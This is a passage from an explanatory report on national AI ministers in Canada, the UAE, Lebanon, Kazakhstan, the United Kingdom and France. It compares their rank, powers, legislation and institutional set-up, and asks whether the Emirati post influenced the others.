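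Solomon tabled his own bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would rewrite the privacy rules for private companies and create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* (2026). The commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater (Government of Canada, 2026). Solomon said he would direct the commission to issue guidance on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set prices, but the new surveillance pricing rules are unlikely to take effect before 2028 (CFJC Today, *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, 2026).

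The same commission would also enforce Miller's online safety rules. This partly answers Geist's complaint, since companies would face one regulator even though two ministers would write the rules. But JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026) reports that Geist criticised the bill for creating a "new digital super-regulator" and pointed out that the regulator could hold secret hearings and make decisions with only one member in place.

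Solomon's most visible role has been convening meetings. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had known about the killer's chatbot activity months earlier and had not told the police. Solomon summoned the company's executives to Ottawa, where they met him, Miller, Fraser and the public safety minister. Experts told Global News they still did not see how he would hold American companies to their commitments.

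Opinions of Solomon's first year depended on what people wanted from him. Cam Linke, who runs Alberta's AI institute, said that having one "focal point" in government had helped a great deal. Wendy Wong, who studies AI and human rights at the University of British Columbia, said Solomon should be the point person for everything to do with AI, not only its economic potential. Both seem right. Industry and researchers now know whom to call, and Carney has backed his minister. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) found both men promoting the same international proposal in December. Solomon has worked around the division of AI policy among ministers, but those whom Geist listed in 2025 still hold most of their share.

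### The Canadian and Emirati posts compared

| | Canada | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Full cabinet minister | Minister of state with a seat in the cabinet |
| Staff | His own office, with support from the industry department | A small policy office until June 2026, then a federal authority |
| Budget | No departmental budget of his own; AI money passes through several departments and agencies | The 2017 announcement gave no figure |
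| Legal powers | Responsible for the private-sector privacy law; regulators enforce it | No power over other bodies until June 2026; his Authority now has the task of checking that federal entities follow its AI and data standards |
| Accountability | An elected member of a parliament that can bring down the government | Appointed; an advisory council can question him but not remove him |

The two ministers differ most in their responsibilities. Al Olama came from the prime minister's own office, and his first task was to get the state to use AI, while others looked after investment and research. Solomon came from television, and he works mostly on business adoption, computing power, research institutes and privacy law. Other ministers hold much of the responsibility for AI inside the public service. Canada's post therefore shows no sign of being copied from the Emirati one. Both ministers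 started without a department, but Canada had its own legal arrangement for that.

Solomon's first year may look untidier than Al Olama's partly because more people were in a position to criticize it. Solomon has to answer the opposition at question period, and the Conservatives quickly called his strategy "very short on details", as Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported. In the UAE, the Federal National Council can question ministers and comment on bills, but the rulers of the emirates appoint half its members and it cannot vote a government out.

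Both governments were reorganising their digital bodies. Sheikh Mohammed announced the Authority that Al Olama chairs, and the next day Solomon asked Parliament to create a commission that he would not run.

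## AI ministers in Lebanon, Kazakhstan and the United Kingdom

Lebanon, Kazakhstan and the United Kingdom got their AI ministers in different ways. Lebanon gave the title to a minister of state and has since been trying to build a ministry under him. Kazakhstan reorganised and renamed its digital ministry. Britain promoted a junior minister and broke up his department at the same time. Lebanon came closest to acknowledging the Emirati example, but only vaguely.

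### Lebanon

Kamal Shehadi has been Lebanon's Minister of the Displaced and its Minister of State for Technology and Artificial Intelligence since February 2025, three months before Canada appointed Solomon. TahawulTech's *Lebanon joins global tech race* describes him as an economist with a doctorate from Columbia University who has chaired Lebanon's telecoms regulator and held senior jobs at telecoms companies across the Middle East.

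Parliament has never passed a law creating Shehadi's AI office. His press office said this was not unusual in a July 2026 statement, which the broadcaster Al-Manar published as *شحادة موضحا* (2026). The office of the minister of state for administrative development (OMSAR) has no founding law either, and the statement said the two offices have the same legal standing.

The cabinet has approved a bill to turn Shehadi's office into a full Ministry of Technology and Artificial Intelligence. It would be Lebanon's first new ministry since 1993, when the government created the Ministry of the Displaced. According to TahawulTech, the new ministry would write the national digital strategy, oversee a single online platform for public services, improve cybersecurity, protect personal data and promote the digital economy. Shehadi said the decision showed political will to build an economy "rooted in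 knowledge, technology, and digital transformation". He also hoped to persuade Lebanese people abroad to invest in the country or return.

Parliament had still not passed the bill in mid-November 2026, and the obstacle seems to be a dispute over who controls digital government. Under a 2021 decision by an earlier government, OMSAR coordinated the public sector's move to digital services. In March 2025 the cabinet gave that task to a committee of ministers under the deputy prime minister, Tarek Mitri. The newspaper Al-Akhbar then reported that the government was failing to settle a dispute between Shehadi and Fadi Makki, the minister in charge of OMSAR. Shehadi's office denied that he was trying to take over digital government, which it called the responsibility of the whole government. But it also called the existing digital strategy, from 2019, outdated and too narrow, and said Lebanon needed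 an entirely new one.

On 9 November the joint parliamentary committees were due to approve the bill. According to MTV Lebanon's *اللجان المشتركة ناقشت مشروعي قانونين* (2026), deputy speaker Elias Bou Saab said afterwards that members had disagreed about the powers of the new ministry and of another ministry, and that the committees had lost their quorum before the vote. He did not name the other ministry, but it was most likely OMSAR, given the quarrel in July and Makki's presence at the session. Shehadi said the members who walked out had chosen to take a political position, and that the country needed the ministry whoever ran it. He asked for another session before Thursday. That Thursday he discussed his projects with President Joseph Aoun, and MTV Lebanon still called him a minister of state. No later vote is known.

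Shehadi has started work without waiting for the law. He told TahawulTech that his team had begun digital projects in more than half of Lebanon's ministries, including work on health records and the civil registry. By August 2026 he was consulting other ministers on a national strategy called "The AI-Native Republic", according to MTV Lebanon. His coordinating role resembles the one Al Olama had before the new Emirati authority. Sheikh Mohammed announced that the UAE's digital government staff would move to a body under Al Olama, whereas Shehadi has to win over a fellow minister and a divided parliament to get a comparable concentration of powers.

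TahawulTech also asked Shehadi how Lebanon would work with more advanced countries in the region. He replied that the region "offers valuable models" and that its leaders had been supportive. He didn't name the UAE, and the successes he had in mind were in digital services, not in how governments divide work among ministers. He then said the whole world offered valuable models too, and that Lebanon "isn't destined to follow".

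The UAE was probably among the countries he was thinking of, since it is one of the region's best-known examples of digital government. The two ministers also hold the same rank and have a similar idea of the job, which Shehadi described as being an "orchestrator" of public bodies, private expertise and foreign practice. But Lebanon already had ministers of state without a ministry founded in law, and Shehadi's office cited OMSAR when it had to defend its own legal standing. The Emirati example may well have influenced the subject of the post, and perhaps what Shehadi does with it, but the post's legal form has an obvious source in Lebanon.

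### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in his address to the nation on 8 September 2025, and signed the decree ten days later. According to Asia-Plus, a news outlet in Tajikistan, he formed the ministry by reorganising the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry. The old ministry's work on innovation went to the Ministry of Science and Higher Education.

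Tokayev wanted the new minister to be a deputy prime minister, a higher rank than Al Olama, Solomon or any British AI minister has held. The job went to Zhaslan Madiyev, who had run the old ministry, so unlike Al Olama and Shehadi, he started with an existing organisation and its staff.

Tokayev justified the ministry by saying that Kazakhstan had to adapt its system of government to a new technological era and make it more transparent and efficient. The ministry's main task would be to use AI to modernise the economy, and the government would combine its digital projects in one national strategy, Digital Qazaqstan. Ali (2025), in *Kazakhstan Establishes Ministry Of Artificial Intelligence To Spearhead Digital Nation Transformation*, reported that Tokayev wanted a fully digital state within three years. His plans included AI lessons in schools and a Digital Code to standardise the rules for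 data, digital platforms and AI.

Tokayev put AI at the front of an existing digital ministry's name, whereas Sheikh Mohammed started with a minister for AI and added the digital economy in 2020 and most of digital government in 2026. Both countries now keep AI and digital government together, but Kazakhstan combined them nine months earlier, so it cannot have taken that arrangement from the new Emirati authority.

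Asia-Plus ended its report by saying that similar institutions already existed and that the UAE had been the first country to establish a "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence". The outlet did not attribute this comparison to Tokayev, and it was slightly wrong, because the UAE had created a minister and not a ministry. Its next example was Diella, an AI system that Albania had named as its minister for public procurement. Diella has little in common with either post except the words "AI" and "minister".

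Ali's article doesn't mention the Emirati post, although the UAE's state news agency, which carried it, had reason to claim some credit. The omission is only weak evidence that the post had no influence, because the agency was republishing a story from another broadcaster, TV BRICS. Al Olama praised Kazakhstan in Astana that October, after the decree, so his praise cannot explain it, though contacts between the two governments could have started earlier. It is unclear whether Tokayev's advisers studied the Emirati post. If they did, they don't seem to have taken much from its design. They chose a full ministry and a much higher rank, and a digital ministry would probably have taken on the job of getting the state to use AI anyway.

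### The United Kingdom

Britain had two AI ministers before Kanishka Narayan. According to Wikipedia's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Online Safety*, Viscount Camrose became minister for AI and intellectual property in March 2023, and Feryal Clark followed him in July 2024 as minister for AI and digital government. Narayan took over in September 2025. All three were parliamentary under-secretaries, the lowest rank of minister, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government's page for Narayan's old job, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, also lists semiconductors and the office that grants patents among his duties.

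On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, promoted Narayan to Minister of State for AI. *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin, took its title from the most widely reported part of the news. The official notice, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), says more precisely that Narayan "will attend Cabinet". This does not make him a full cabinet minister, as Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. He works in two departments, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, each headed by a more senior minister.

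Burnham also dissolved DSIT, which Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, had created three years before. Science and innovation went to the business department, and the digital service went to the culture department. The government justified this in its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), by saying that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of all future industry, culture and public services. Al Olama argues for a minister of AI from much the same premise. Although Burnham used it to abolish a technology department, he kept a minister for AI and gave him a higher rank.

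#### Where the post sits now

Narayan's official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, divides his portfolio between the two departments:

- In the business department, he is responsible for AI policy, data infrastructure, AI Growth Zones, computing power for researchers, AI for science, robotics, semiconductors, Sovereign AI, and the adoption of AI across the economy.
- In the Cabinet Office, he is responsible for AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute, the public sector's adoption of AI and, together with the Treasury, an AI Economics Institute.

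Half of this is industrial work that other people do in the UAE, and the other half is close to Al Olama's job. But Narayan has to get the public sector to use AI without controlling the Government Digital Service or the AI incubator inside it, which both now belong to the culture department. Al Olama had a similar problem until June 2026.

Dunlop objected that Narayan had split responsibilities "instead of having a united department behind him", and that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Ball feared that Burnham had spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it, and doubted how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day. The official list of duties partly eases that doubt by giving him most of the AI work in both departments, but it doesn't specify what happens when he and the culture department disagree. A consultant who works closely with the government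 told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October, "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs".

The AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and promotes AI in public services, also has rather complicated lines of authority. According to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to the head of the civil service. But its chair, Lord Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham, the prime minister, which could greatly help Narayan as a minister of state or make him unnecessary.

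#### The cabinet committee

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he would set up and chair a cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". A British cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can take decisions on behalf of the whole cabinet, so this one could settle disputes among the departments that took over DSIT's work, which Narayan cannot do by himself. It may be the best answer so far to Dunlop's complaint, though the announcement does not list its members or mention Narayan.

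The government's emphasis had also changed since July, when it talked mostly about growth and public services. By November Burnham was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control. This makes the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models, a more important part of Narayan's portfolio than it seemed in the summer. The description of Al Olama's post includes no equivalent of the institute.

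In both the UK and the UAE, a more senior figure now chairs a committee of ministers on AI, and the AI minister does not make the final decisions. But British prime ministers have used cabinet committees for generations and did not need an Emirati example.

#### The models Britain named

None of the main official announcements about Narayan's promotion, the Taskforce or the cabinet committee mentions the UAE. The government's stated model for the Taskforce was Britain's own Vaccines Taskforce from the COVID-19 pandemic, which it said showed that a unit with real power and "clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could achieve a great deal. The Taskforce's new home, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, also has a British source. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, traced the office to a 2024 recommendation from a commission of the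 Institute for Government, the think tank that published Dunlop's criticism.

Narayan said AI was now at the cabinet table because it was probably "the most significant technology in human history". The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* quotes him describing Burnham's invitation as "a sign of his deep commitment to AI's importance". Al Olama said something similar in 2020 about what his own post proved to the world. Politicians tend to describe new posts this way, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

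The British arrangement looks more Emirati than the Canadian one because it puts part of the AI minister's work at the centre of government and gives him the job of getting the state to use AI. A British official could have had Al Olama in mind, but where the government publicly explained its choices, it cited things Britain had already tried or British experts had recommended.

### France and the G7 comparison

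Some observers compared Narayan's new post with earlier ones elsewhere without mentioning the UAE. Akin wrote that Britain was following France and Canada "as G7 nations that have established senior AI positions". Bloomberg made the same comparison, according to the Ukrainian news site ForUA. The UAE is not in the G7, so its absence is no evidence that anyone thought the Emirati post irrelevant. The comparison also doesn't show that Burnham copied France or Canada. It does show that being first in the world matters less when people compare Britain only with other large, rich democracies.

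The French post began in September 2024, when Clara Chappaz became secretary of state for AI and digital affairs. She was a junior minister, attached at first to the ministry for higher education and research and from December 2024 to the economy ministry. France had appointed junior ministers for digital affairs for years, so the government was adding AI to an existing portfolio, much as Tokayev did a year later on a larger scale. Anne Le Hénanff replaced Chappaz in October 2025, also as a junior minister under the economy minister.

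### The three posts compared

| | Lebanon | Kazakhstan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Minister of State for Technology and AI, February 2025 | Minister of AI and Digital Development, with the rank of deputy prime minister, September 2025 | Minister of State for AI, attending Cabinet, July 2026 |
| Made from | A new office; the bill for a full ministry has stalled | The digital ministry, without its innovation work | A junior post in a department that Burnham dissolved |
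| Means | Strategy and coordination, with no founding law | A full ministry and its staff | Duties in two departments, including the AI Taskforce and the AI Security Institute |
| Stated reason | A knowledge-based economy and better public services | A modern economy and more efficient government | Growth, security and public services |
| References to the UAE | Shehadi told TahawulTech that the region had "valuable models" but named no country | Asia-Plus named the UAE as first and did not attribute the comparison to Tokayev | None in the main official announcements, which name the Vaccines Taskforce |
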